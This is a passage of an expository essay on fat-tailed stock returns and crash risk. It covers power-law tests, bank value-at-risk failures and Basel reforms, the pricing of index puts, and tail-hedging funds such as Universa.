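With an alpha near 3, Mandelbrot's critics are right on their main point, that the variance of returns is finite. The standard deviation is therefore meaningful, and the spread of uncorrelated returns grows with the square root of time. Combining many independent investments reduces risk at the usual rate.

But it does not make the Gaussian safe to use. The kurtosis is still infinite, and adding up returns never makes it finite, because the sum keeps the same tail exponent. Skewness, the usual measure of whether large falls outweigh large rises, is also unreliable because it depends on third powers, and at an alpha of exactly 3 the average cubed size of the moves is already infinite.

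The tails are also slow to become Gaussian as returns are measured over longer periods. For independent daily returns that follow a Student t with an alpha of 3, a fall of more than 5 standard deviations is over 5,000 times as likely as under a Gaussian. For 100-day returns, it is still several hundred times as likely. The middle of the distribution becomes Gaussian much sooner, so an investor who checks the fit on ordinary quarters may miss the remaining risk. Volatility clustering slows the change further, and Gopikrishnan and colleagues suggested that it may be why the tails of S&P 500 returns keep nearly the same shape over periods of up to four days.

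### Testing a power law against its rivals

The formula for alpha gives a number for any data, so an estimate near 3 does not prove that the tail follows a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman designed their procedure to deal with this. The researcher tries each observed value as the start of the tail and estimates alpha from the values above it, in essentially the same way as the Hill estimator. For each starting point, the researcher then finds the largest gap between the share of observations above each level and the share that the fitted law implies, and keeps the starting point with the smallest such gap.

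The researcher then tests the fit by generating many artificial data sets from the fitted law, repeating the whole procedure on each, and counting how often the gap is at least as large as in the real data. If this happens in no more than 10 percent of cases, Clauset and his co-authors reject the power law. Otherwise they compare it with rivals such as the lognormal. For each observation in the tail, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves' probability densities. If the average of these logarithms is less than about two standard errors from zero, neither curve fits clearly better.

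The invented record of ten losses, which gave an alpha of about 3, shows how easily two curves can fit the same data about equally well. A thin-tailed exponential curve makes those losses about 1.6 times as likely as the power law does, which is far too small a difference to choose between them. Yet the power law implies a loss of 10 percent about once in 50 years, and the exponential implies one about once in 3,000 years.

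Longer records rule out the exponential more easily, but two other rivals are harder to exclude. One is the lognormal. The other is the stretched exponential,

P(X > x) = e^(−(x/s)^c), with c below 1,

where s sets the scale. Both rivals bend downwards on logarithmic axes, but if the lognormal is wide or c is small, the bend shows only over a large range of x. In the S&P 500 data, about 156 daily losses exceeded 2.85 percent. With an alpha of 2.95, about 20 should exceed twice that level, and only two or three should exceed four times that level. The curves differ most where there are almost no observations.

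In 2005, Yannick Malevergne, Vladilen Pisarenko and Didier Sornette studied a century of daily returns on the Dow and a year of five-minute returns on the Nasdaq. Above high enough thresholds, the power law and the stretched exponential both described the data well, and the researchers' tests could not distinguish between them. In three of the four tails they studied, the estimated alpha was still rising at the highest thresholds, as it would if the tail thinned faster than a power law.

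Santos and Cajueiro found a similar rise in the S&P 500, from 2.5 to about 3, but it seemed to level off near the end, which favours a power law above some threshold. They concede that it can be nearly impossible to tell an exact power law from an approximate one. This is partly because the usual estimator gives most weight to the smallest observations in the tail. In a sample of 10,000, the smallest fifth carry about 90 percent of the weight, so if the threshold is slightly too low, observations from outside the tail can dominate the estimate. They recommend also fitting a line to the logarithms of the observations and their ranks, which spreads the weight more evenly.

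Boor and colleagues compared the power law with the q-Gaussian, using only the returns in the tail. The power law was clearly better for intervals of one to five minutes. For shares, the two tied on average at intervals of about 15 to 25 minutes, and they tied for every share at 194 minutes. Boor and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the q-Gaussian, which also describes ordinary returns. But the far tail of a q-Gaussian is a power law, so the comparison shows little about whether lognormal or stretched exponential tails would do better.

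They also object that the procedure of Clauset and his co-authors gave a fairly constant alpha over longer intervals, although returns were becoming more Gaussian. They call this an artefact because a true Gaussian has no finite alpha. The objection is partly right, since the first two steps of the procedure will find an exponent even in Gaussian data. But sums of returns with a power-law tail keep the same alpha far enough out in the tail, so a constant alpha does not by itself show an error. It would be an artefact only if the fit no longer reached that far, which is quite possible because long intervals leave few observations.

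This uncertainty does not support infinite variance. The lognormal and the stretched exponential both have finite variance and finite kurtosis, so if either is correct, the tails are thinner than the inverse cubic law implies and Mandelbrot's 1963 model is even less accurate. The choice between these distributions and the inverse cubic law determines whether kurtosis is finite, and it affects estimates of how likely a crash larger than any on record is.

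### What might produce the tails

Xavier Gabaix, Gopikrishnan, Plerou and Stanley proposed an explanation for the inverse cubic law based on the size of investors. They argued that a few very large funds give trading volumes an alpha of about 1.5, and that a trade of size V moves the price in proportion to √V. To move the price by more than x, a trade must then exceed some multiple of x², and the chance of that is proportional to (x²)^(−1.5), or x^(−3). This is the inverse cubic law, but the derivation holds only if both assumptions are right.

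Others think that traders amplify each other's actions. Some traders buy because they take a rising price as a sign that other people know something, and some copy the prevailing mood whatever the price does. Hashimoto simulated a market of 200 traders with every combination of these two behaviors and unequal investor size. With none of the three, alpha was 4.03. Unequal size alone reduced it to 3.82, copying the mood to 3.30, and following past price moves to 3.14. With all three, it was 2.95, the same as in the Japanese data.

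The exact match is not strong evidence, because Hashimoto chose the settings that brought the simulated tails closest to the real ones. The estimates also use the largest 5 percent of moves, and on that measure even Gaussian returns would have an apparent alpha of about 6. The ranking is more informative, and suggests that price feedback matters most over minutes, though copying may matter more over weeks, which the simulation did not cover.

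Changing volatility can also produce fat tails, as GARCH models show, and so can changing correlations between shares. In *Multivariate Distributions in Non–Stationary Complex Systems II*, Heckens, Manolakis and colleagues (2024) studied returns over one and ten seconds for 479 shares in the S&P 500 during 2014. When they pooled many trading days, the tails were fatter than within single days, which they attribute to correlations that shift from day to day. The combination of shares that represents the market as a whole had fatter tails than most other combinations. This is a problem for investors who rely on holding many shares, because they are still exposed to movements of the whole market.

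These explanations are compatible, and Bouchaud doubts that there is a single correct one. He stresses that many large price jumps have no identifiable public news behind them, which counts against Fama's early suggestion that returns inherit their fat tails from the news. He also doubts that private news explains the jumps, because an informed trader has every reason not to move the price suddenly. He thinks that borrowing, many traders holding the same positions, and a shortage of willing buyers can turn a small disturbance into a crash. Competition may make this worse if it pushes traders to borrow more and keep smaller safety margins in calm periods.

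Bouchaud would therefore keep Mandelbrot's insight that markets themselves produce extremes, but replace the stable law with models of changing volatility. He finds the stable law "too rigid" because real returns have some finite moments and volatility moves between calm and turbulent states. He adds that enthusiasm for power laws could itself become a dogma if researchers stop testing them against data and stop looking for the mechanisms behind them.

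## Bank risk models and the crashes they missed

If share returns have an alpha near 3, the Gaussian seriously underestimates the chance of a crash. Mandelbrot and Taleb said that financial institutions used it anyway and that it ruined some of them. Banks' risk models did fail in 1998 and in 2007–08, but the Gaussian was only one possible cause. Some firms had borrowed so much that a modest loss could bankrupt them, and many held assets they couldn't sell quickly.

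### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, stated chance of exceeding over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is 2 million dollars, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. Large banks began using VaR in the early 1990s. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, allowed them to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses.

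Value at risk (VaR) does not measure how large losses are on days when they exceed the VaR threshold. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those days, which at the 99 percent level are the worst 1 percent.

The table compares the two measures, in millions of dollars, for a portfolio whose daily results average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 million dollars. The fat-tailed curve is again a Student t with an alpha of 3.

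| Level | VaR, Gaussian | VaR, Student t | Expected shortfall, Gaussian | Expected shortfall, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.36 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| 97.5% | 1.96 | 1.84 | 2.34 | 2.91 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 4.04 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 5.90 | 3.37 | 8.90 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 12.82 | 3.96 | 19.25 |

At the 95 percent level, the Gaussian model gives a higher VaR than the fat-tailed model, so a risk manager who checked it only at that level would think it slightly cautious. At 99 percent, the Gaussian VaR is too low by about a tenth. For a loss that comes once in 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, the fat-tailed VaR is more than three times the Gaussian VaR, and the fat-tailed expected shortfall is nearly five times the Gaussian one.

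Under a Gaussian, the ratio of expected shortfall to VaR approaches 1 far out in the tail, so a loss beyond an extreme threshold is usually only slightly larger than the threshold. Under a power law with tail exponent alpha, the ratio approaches alpha/(alpha − 1), which is 1.5 when alpha is 3. Expected shortfall is infinite if alpha is 1 or less.

The table also gives a benchmark for banks' records. If a bank set its 99 percent VaR with a Gaussian but its results followed this Student t, losses would exceed VaR on 1.4 percent of days. That is three or four times a year instead of two or three, so the wrong curve alone would make little difference at the 99 percent level.

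VaR can also miss a risk entirely. Suppose a trader earns 50,000 dollars on 991 days out of 1,000 and loses 5 million on the other nine. The 99 percent VaR shows no loss, because the large loss happens on fewer than 1 percent of days. Expected shortfall at the same level is about 4.5 million. Taleb objects to VaR partly because it rewards traders for moving their losses beyond the threshold.

### 1987, 1998 and August 2007

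The Dow's 22.6 percent fall on 19 October 1987 was the last of four consecutive daily falls, which *Critical Market Crashes* puts at 30.7 percent in total. Banks did not yet use VaR, so the crash tests the Gaussian itself. An index has no debts, so the figure measures only the size of the shock. If the daily standard deviation was 1 percent, such a fall is practically impossible under a Gaussian. *Critical Market Crashes* fits the Dow's losses with an exponential curve, which has a fatter tail than the Gaussian but still implies a wait of more than 10 trillion years. The Student t with an alpha of 3 implies a wait of about 220 years.

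Volatility clustering explains only part of the crash. The market fell 3.8, 2.4 and 4.6 percent on the three previous trading days. Under Kiriliouk and Zhou's later GARCH estimates for the S&P 500, these falls would have raised the forecast standard deviation from 1 percent to about 2.1 percent by Monday. The crash was still more than 10 times that size. If the shocks follow a Student t with an alpha of 4, close to what Kiriliouk and Zhou found, a fall that large had roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance that morning.

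Long-Term Capital Management is a harder case to interpret. The fund bet that small price gaps between similar securities would close, and at the start of 1998 its assets were about 25 times its capital, so a 4 percent fall in the assets would wipe out the owners. Borrowing magnifies ordinary daily swings and disasters alike, so it does not change how many standard deviations a loss amounts to, but it determines whether the fund survives. The partners' talk of a "10 sigma" event therefore explains at most why the loss surprised them, and does not excuse borrowing too much to survive one.

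Other funds had made the same bets, so they all tried to sell at once after Russia defaulted in August 1998. Taleb counts at least sixty people with finance doctorates who "blew up" in that period on similar trades, using the same risk management methods. A standard deviation estimated when these funds were trading normally was a poor guide to how far prices would move when they were all selling.

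Crowded positions probably mattered in August 2007 too. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost 27 percent since the start of the year when Viniar made his remark about 25-standard-deviation moves. Dowd and colleagues calculated that if losses were Gaussian, losses of that size on two consecutive days would be about as likely as winning the British lottery 42 times in a row. Yet the main share indexes did not crash that month. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later argued that one or more large funds had probably liquidated their positions quickly, moving prices against other funds that held the same shares.

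If they are right, a fatter-tailed curve fitted to earlier returns would have made the losses less surprising but might still have missed the danger, because the data came from a time when the funds were not all trying to leave. Viniar said the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be".

### The Gaussian copula and mortgage securities

The Gaussian assumption was explicit in the market for mortgage securities. Banks pooled many mortgages and sold claims on them, called tranches, which bore losses in a fixed order. A senior tranche lost money only after losses from defaults had wiped out the tranches below it, so its value depended on how likely many borrowers were to default together.

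A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how several quantities depend on one another, whatever their separate distributions. In 2000 David Li, an analyst at a risk-management firm, proposed using a Gaussian copula for defaults, and it became the market's standard method. In the simplest version, borrower i defaults if

Zᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

falls below a threshold. M stands for the state of the economy and eᵢ for the borrower's own luck. Both are independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between borrowers.

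Suppose each borrower in a very large pool has a 5 percent chance of defaulting, and a senior tranche loses money if more than 30 percent default. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 7,000. Raising the correlation to 0.3 increases it to 1 in 72, while doubling the default probability and leaving the correlation at 0.1 increases it to about 1 in 150. A bank could therefore badly misprice the tranche, even with the right copula, by using default rates from years when house prices were rising.

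A senior tranche carries the risk of extreme joint losses, which the Gaussian copula understates. Under this copula, if two assets have a correlation of 0.3 and one has a 1-in-100 loss, the other has an equally rare loss 5.6 percent of the time. For 1-in-10,000 losses, the figure drops to 0.4 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero as losses become rarer. Kiriliouk and Zhou call assets with this property tail independent. Under a Student t copula with three degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the figure levels off at about 22 percent.

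The copula contributed to the 2008 crisis, but the inputs may have done as much harm. Dowd and colleagues quote a commentator who scorned Citigroup, whose models still valued its subprime portfolio at 55 billion dollars in September 2007. He blamed the bank for buying loans to people who were never going to repay, a problem that no choice of copula could correct.

### How banks' own forecasts performed

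Banks' value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts were usually too cautious, but some losses far exceeded them. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied daily 99 percent VaR forecasts at six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses should have exceeded VaR on 1 percent of days, but on average they did so on less than half a percent. Nearly all of these exceedances came between August and October 1998, and they were large. At two banks, the average amount by which losses exceeded VaR was about as large as the average VaR, and at a third it was more than three times as large.

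Berkowitz and O'Brien also fitted a simple GARCH model to each bank's trading results, without using data on the bank's current holdings. It reacted much faster than the banks' own models. In those three months, the GARCH VaR rose by 80 to 250 percent at four of the five banks that had exceedances, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20 and +30 percent.

The same pattern appeared on a larger scale a decade later. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared five large American banks' forecasts with their trading results before June 2007 and during the crisis that followed.

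| Bank | Days with losses beyond VaR, before the crisis | Days with losses beyond VaR, in the crisis | Largest loss beyond VaR in the crisis, as a multiple of average VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 38 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 26 |
| 5 | – | 2.7% | 2.7 |

Before the crisis, VaR forecasts at the four banks with data were roughly twice the loss the banks actually exceeded on 1 percent of days. During the crisis, two banks raised their forecasts so slowly that the forecasts had no significant relation to the size of the next day's profit or loss. Losses in the crisis also exceeded the forecasts of GARCH models fitted to the banks' results too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own forecasts, and the GARCH exceedances did not cluster. However, the GARCH models overreacted to large one-day losses.

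The consulting firm McKinsey reported a similar pattern in a wider group of banks, many of which had more than 30 exceedances in 2007–08, when three to five would have been normal. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the banks' risk forecasts were too high again after the crisis.

Banks' VaR estimates were cautious partly because banks counted fee income in their daily results but left it out of VaR, which made losses beyond VaR rarer. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, added that supervisors penalise banks more for understating risk than for overstating it. A bank whose losses exceed VaR too often may have to hold more capital, so it has a reason to set VaR high, which makes a weak model look safe in calm years.

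### March 2020 and April 2025

On 16 March 2020 the Dow fell 12.9 percent. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a Gaussian to the index's daily returns from 2015 to 2022 and gets a standard deviation of 1.19 percent. By that measure the fall was about 11 standard deviations, even though the data include the crash.

But the two trading days before 16 March had brought a fall of 10 percent and a rise of more than 9 percent. Applying the S&P 500's GARCH equation to the Dow's daily moves from late February gives a forecast standard deviation of about 5.5 percent for 16 March. That day's fall was therefore about 2.4 standard deviations, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. The first large fall, 3.6 percent on 24 February, was more surprising, at about 5 standard deviations if volatility had been 0.7 percent until then.

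The falls of April 2025, after the American government announced sweeping tariffs, followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The S&P 500 lost 4.8 percent on 3 April and 6.0 percent the next day. If the standard deviation beforehand was 1 percent, a Gaussian implies a fall like the first about once in 6,000 years, while a Student t with an alpha of 3 implies one in slightly over two years. The second fall was larger but less surprising, because it was only about 3.3 standard deviations after the GARCH adjustment.

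These calculations use share indexes, and a bank's portfolio may behave quite differently. But the results agree with Kiriliouk and Zhou's formal test, which included data from March 2020 and found that forecasts were much more accurate with GARCH than without it.

### How much of the blame belongs to the Gaussian

Defenders of the banks reply that few banks used a plain Gaussian for their trading risks, and evidence from O'Brien and Szerszen supports this. Three of the five banks they studied used historical simulation, which applies past market moves to the current portfolio and reads VaR off the results without fitting a curve. A fourth used a version that gave more weight to recent volatility. Only the fifth derived its VaR from a fitted distribution.

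The size of the failure also suggests that the Gaussian assumption was not the main cause. In the earlier benchmark, using the wrong curve raised the share of exceedances only from 1 to 1.4 percent. A Gaussian model whose standard deviation is too low by a factor of 1.8 would reach 10 percent, the share at the worst bank. Kiriliouk and Zhou used extreme value theory to estimate the S&P 500's 99 percent loss from 2000–07 data, and the index exceeded it 27 times in 2008 instead of the expected two or three. A threshold taken directly from past data was exceeded 26 times. Neither method assumes a Gaussian distribution, and both failed because the market had become much more volatile.

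This reply shows that the Gaussian was not the main reason for the number of exceedances, but historical simulation can still underestimate the worst losses. It cannot produce a loss larger than the worst day in its window would cause, and the banks' windows averaged about three years. For the fat-tailed portfolio in the first table, the worst of 750 days would typically cost about 6 million dollars, while the loss expected once a century is about 17 million. A bank that uses historical simulation avoids the Gaussian but still makes the mistake Taleb warned about, taking a short calm period as a guide to the extremes.

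Taleb's claim that VaR made banks take more risk has weaker support. He cites experiments in which irrelevant numbers swayed professionals, including German judges who gave longer sentences after rolling high numbers on dice. These experiments show that a number can influence an expert, but not that VaR reports led traders to take larger positions. A better argument is that VaR gives traders an incentive to hide losses beyond its threshold, since this applies even to traders who fully understand the measure.

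### What regulators changed

Regulators accepted much of the criticism. IFLR's *PRIMER*, a guide to the market risk rules, lists among VaR's faults its use of the Gaussian distribution, which could mislead in times of stress, and its assumption that a bank could sell its positions within a fixed period. The Basel Committee adopted interim rules in 2009. In 2016 it adopted a full replacement, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which it revised in 2019.

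The new rules replace VaR at 99 percent with expected shortfall at 97.5 percent. Under a Gaussian, the two are almost equal (expected shortfall is 2.34 million and VaR is 2.33 million in the first table), so a bank with thin-tailed risks needs about the same capital as before. Under the Student t, expected shortfall is 11 percent higher than VaR. The change is therefore modest for an ordinary fat-tailed portfolio, but large for the trader with nine disasters in 1,000 days, whose measured risk rises from nothing to about 1.8 million.

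Other parts of the rules address the failures of 2007–08 more directly. Banks must base expected shortfall on a period of market stress, so a few calm years no longer lower the capital requirement. They must also assume that some positions take much longer to sell than others, and hold extra capital against risks with too few observed prices to model.

Taleb says expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed VaR, is as defective as VaR because past losses do not predict future ones. O'Brien and Szerszen's results partly support him. Their estimates of expected shortfall, from GARCH combined with extreme value theory, were reasonably close before the crisis, but actual losses beyond VaR were much larger than estimated during it. Expected shortfall measures something more useful than VaR does, but it takes more data to estimate equally well because it depends on the sizes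 of a few extreme losses.

O'Brien and Szerszen recommend adding stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a chosen scenario, however improbable. These tests don't require a probability, but someone has to choose the scenario, and Taleb thinks people choose ones that are too mild. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to make its stress test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Banks will find such a test easier to plan for, but also easier to pass without reducing the risks it leaves out.

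Adoption of the Basel rules is slow and uneven. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lists Canada and Japan among the countries that already apply them. The European Union is due to follow on 1 January 2027, after two postponements, but the Commission plans to let banks cancel out, for three years, any increase in capital from the new rules. Britain expects to introduce the standardised approach, in which regulators set the formula, in 2027 and banks' own models in 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026, and the Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final version for 10 December, according to Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

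Perhaps few banks will use their own expected shortfall models to set capital. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that BMO and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach. Regulators have since proposed easier conditions for internal models, but the risk managers cited in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) expect only a small increase in their use.

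## Whether markets underprice crashes

If investors underestimate the chance of a crash, protection against one should be too cheap. Anyone who kept buying it would lose a little in most years but more than make up for those losses in crashes. Taleb argued in a 2004 paper that investors like steady small gains and neglect the rare large loss, which would lead them to underprice protection. Researchers can test the claim by looking at what buyers of crash protection have earned.

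### Put options and the volatility smile

A put option on a share index pays its owner if the index ends below a fixed level, called the strike, on a set date. Suppose an index stands at 1,000 and an investor buys a one-month put with a strike of 940. If the index ends the month at 840, the put pays 100. If it ends above 940, the put pays nothing and the investor loses the purchase price, called the premium. Traders call this put "out of the money" because its strike is below the index's current level. A put with a strike of 1,000 is "at the money".

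The Black–Scholes formula calculates an option's price on the assumption that returns are Gaussian with constant volatility. Traders also use it in reverse to find an option's implied volatility, which is the volatility at which the formula gives the market price. If traders believed the formula's assumptions, implied volatility would be the same for every strike, and before the crash of October 1987 it nearly was for US index options. Since then, puts with low strikes have had much higher implied volatility than at-the-money options. Economists call this the volatility smile, or skew, and Wallmeier (2017) describes a continuing debate over whether it is too steep.

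The smile makes crash protection much more expensive. At an implied volatility of 15 percent a year, the put with a strike of 940 costs about 1.40. At 20 percent it costs about 4.10, nearly three times as much. A trader who charges the higher price still uses the formula but no longer uses a single Gaussian for crashes. Mandelbrot and Taleb's complaint about the bell curve has therefore been out of date for the pricing of index puts since 1987, though the higher price could still be too low.

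### What buyers of puts have earned

Even a fairly priced put should lose money on average, because share prices tend to rise and a put is a bet that they will fall. Coval and Shumway (2001), in *Expected Option Returns*, showed that under mild assumptions a put's expected return is below the risk-free interest rate, and is lower still for puts with lower strikes. To remove the effect of rising prices, they also studied straddles, which combine a put and a call (an option that pays if the index rises) at the same strike and gain from a large move in either direction. In data ending in 1995, at-the-money straddles with no net exposure to the index's direction lost about 3 percent a week.

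Losses on puts alone were much larger. Bondarenko (2014), in *Why Are Put Options So Expensive?*, first circulated in 2003, found that from August 1987 to January 2000 buyers of at-the-money puts on the S&P 500 lost an average of 40 percent a month, and buyers of puts far out of the money lost 95 percent. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2006), in *Understanding Index Option Returns*, extended the record to June 2005 and calculated the average monthly return from buying one-month puts and holding them until they expired.

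| Period | Strike 6 percent below the index | At the money |
|---|---|---|
| August 1987 – June 2005 | −56.8% | −29.9% |
| January 1988 – June 2005 | −65.2% | −34.1% |
| January 1995 – September 2000 | −85.5% | −50.5% |
| October 2000 – February 2003 | +67.2% | +48.2% |

Over the whole period, buyers of the 6 percent puts got back about 43 cents for each dollar of premium. Leaving out the last five months of 1987, which include the crash, lowers the average return by about 8 percentage points. One crash missing from the sample could therefore explain part of the loss, but not all of it. Buyers would have needed about eight more periods like those five months to break even.

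### Why losses need not mean overpricing

One explanation is that buyers pay a fair premium for someone else to bear the risk of a crash. A put pays when most investors have just lost money and need it most, so they may accept a poor average return, as homeowners do on fire insurance. Brokers' customers hold more far out-of-the-money index puts than they have sold, so dealers have to take the other side, and they want to be paid for losses that arrive at the worst time. On this account, put buyers could lose money on average even if investors estimated the chance of a crash correctly. If the premium were large enough, buyers could lose money even if investors underestimated that chance.

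Crash insurance cannot be the whole explanation, because out-of-the-money calls have also had poor returns, and they pay off when share prices soar. Hu and Liu (2019), in *The Pricing of Volatility and Jump Risks*, argue that investors pay for protection against rising volatility, which both puts and calls provide. Other economists use models in which investors give small probabilities too much weight. If those models are right, people overpay for options that pay off in rare events, which contradicts Taleb's argument.

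The other explanation is that the data contain too few crashes. Economists call this a peso problem, after a period when investors expected a devaluation of the Mexican peso that had not yet happened. Bondarenko devised a test meant to work even if crashes were missing from the data, and put prices failed it. *Put Options Are Not Too Expensive* replies that his test allows for final index levels missing from the sample but not for missing paths to those levels.

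Broadie and his co-authors tested how much of put buyers' losses could be due to luck. They simulated 25,000 histories, each as long as the real one, in which share prices followed the Black–Scholes model and puts carried no extra charge for crash risk. The expected return on the 6 percent put was −20.6 percent a month, but in 90 percent of histories the average monthly return fell anywhere between −65 and +28 percent. In 8 percent of histories, buyers did at least as badly as real buyers had. When volatility also varied over time, that share rose to 24 percent.

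Luck is a worse explanation for options closer to the money. For puts 2 percent below the index, buyers did as badly as they actually did in only 0.4 percent of the Black–Scholes histories and 3 percent of those with changing volatility. Straddles also lost too consistently for chance to be a good explanation. At-the-money implied volatility averaged 17 percent, while actual volatility was 15 percent. Broadie and colleagues could explain this gap with either a premium for sudden price jumps or traders' uncertainty about the true volatility.

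The evidence that options are expensive is therefore strong near the money but weak further out, where the argument about crashes applies. Broadie and his co-authors left out strikes more than 6 percent below the index because too many prices were missing, and a strike 6 percent below isn't very remote.

### Ilmanen and Taleb

Antti Ilmanen of the investment firm AQR surveyed the returns on many kinds of investment in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* (2012). He called the evidence "unambiguous": selling insurance-like assets had paid in the long run, and buying catastrophe insurance had not. His insurance-like strategies included selling puts and the currency carry trade, in which an investor borrows at a low rate in one currency and lends at a higher rate in another. In a passage that Quantpedia's *New related paper to #6 & #7* quotes, he allowed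 that tail insurance might still be useful for diversification, because its rare gains come when investors value them most.

In a 2013 comment in the same journal, Taleb objected that Ilmanen had left out the losses that matter most. Ilmanen's data excluded the crash of 1987 and bank loans, which resemble insurance because the lender earns steady interest until many borrowers default together. Taleb cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that the losses of 2008 exceeded $5 trillion and said this would cancel every gain anyone had ever made from selling tail risk, but he did not estimate those gains.

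His more careful argument concerned how much a remote option can pay. If the market moves by 12 daily standard deviations, an option with a strike that far away returns about 5,000 times what it costs to hold for a day. For a move of 20 standard deviations, it returns 230,000 times that cost. With 250 trading days a year, a buyer who always held such options would break even if the smaller move came once in 20 years, or the larger once in 920 years. A few decades of profits therefore cannot show that selling them is safe.

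The logic is sound, but the volatility smile makes the numbers less convincing. Taleb measures distance in standard deviations based on the option's own implied volatility, which is high for remote puts. If that volatility is 40 percent a year, one daily standard deviation is 2.5 percent, and a 20-sigma move would halve the market in a day. The Dow's fall on 19 October 1987 would have been a 9-sigma move.

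Taleb added that buyers can profit before the market reaches the strike. If implied volatility quadruples, an option 15 standard deviations away becomes about 3,300 times as valuable, and its owner can sell it. He counted at least six such jumps in 25 years in the VIX, an index of implied volatility for S&P 500 options. Studies that assume buyers hold every put until it expires leave out these sales. But in the same comment he called the VIX a poor guide to the tails because at-the-money options dominate it. Its jumps therefore do not show that remote puts gained this much.

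Ilmanen replied that he had never recommended selling insurance. He had found that sellers earn positive returns in the long run but suffer sharp losses in bad times, and he thought Taleb was highly certain of ideas that were at best plausible speculation. The two men disagreed less than their tone suggested, since Taleb accepted that at-the-money options are too expensive and said he used to sell them. For moderately low strikes, the later part of Taleb's objection about 1987 fails, because Broadie and his co-authors included the crash and buyers still lost heavily. For very low strikes, there is too little data to support either Ilmanen's word "unambiguous" or any claim that those puts are cheap.

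### How a losing hedge can raise growth

Tail-hedging funds buy options, or similar contracts, that pay off when markets fall severely, while their clients keep most of their money in shares. The best known is Universa Investments, which the trader Mark Spitznagel founded in 2007. He and Taleb had started an earlier fund, Empirica, in 1999. Segal (2020) reports in *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World* that Taleb is Universa's "distinguished scientific adviser" but does not manage its investments.

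Spitznagel argues that investors should judge a hedge by its effect on the growth of the whole portfolio. Large losses reduce compound growth disproportionately, since an investor who loses 50 percent must gain 100 percent to recover. A hedge that limits such losses can make its owner richer even if the hedge itself loses money on average.

The table tests this in an imaginary market where shares gain 10 percent in nine years out of ten and lose 40 percent in the tenth. At the start of each year, the hedged investor invests 99 percent of her money in shares and 1 percent in puts that pay only in the crash year. The puts return an average of 90 cents per dollar of premium in one version and 43 cents in the other, the same as the 6 percent puts did.

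| Portfolio | Ordinary year | Crash year | Average return | Compound growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | +10% | −40% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| With puts returning 90 cents | +8.9% | −31.6% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| With puts returning 43 cents | +8.9% | −36.3% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

Spitznagel's argument is mathematically correct. The puts that return 90 cents per dollar are a bad investment by themselves, but they raise the portfolio's growth by nearly half a percentage point a year, while the puts that return 43 cents reduce it. In this example, the hedge has to return more than about 63 cents per dollar to beat holding only shares. To beat a mixture of shares and cash that loses the same amount in the crash, it has to return more than 50 cents, if cash earns nothing. Compounding makes a losing hedge worth buying only up to a certain price, so the argument still requires evidence about what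 hedges cost.

### Universa's record

Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020) reported that the fund gained 3,612 percent in March 2020 and 4,144 percent in the first quarter. Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* later explained that Universa had measured the March return against the capital required to hold its positions in that period, excluding the premiums clients had paid in earlier years. Universa's stated assets were about 6 billion dollars at the time, and a 3,612 percent return on all of them would have been 217 billion.

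The effect on a whole portfolio is more informative. In a letter described in Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night*, Spitznagel reported results for a hypothetical portfolio with 3.33 percent in Universa and the rest in the S&P 500. It gained 0.4 percent in March 2020, when the index lost 12.4 percent. The Universa share must have gained about 370 percent, which is a tenth of the headline figure but still extraordinary. With an index of tail-risk funds in place of Universa, the portfolio lost 11.4 percent, which implies that the hedge gained about 18 percent.

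Universa's long-run figures are even more surprising. The firm reported in its January 2023 letter that a portfolio with 2 percent in Universa and 98 percent in the S&P 500 had grown by 11.8 percent a year over 15 years, compared with 9.6 percent for the index alone. To add this much, the hedge must have made a large profit rather than just losing less than expected. The average buyer of index puts lost money.

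These are the firm's own calculations for hypothetical portfolios, and they assume the client moves money between shares and the hedge every quarter. They start just before the 2008 crisis and leave out Empirica. *How to trade like the investor who made $1bn in a day* reports that Spitznagel declines to confirm that out-of-the-money options produced the 2020 return. Even if the figures are right, outsiders can't tell whether crash protection is underpriced or Universa is unusually good at trading it.

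Such hedges do not pay off in every decline. In 2022 share prices fell too gradually for most tail-risk strategies to profit. But Universa made 100 percent on its capital in the tariff turmoil of April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Black swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator*.

### CalPERS and the dispute over cost

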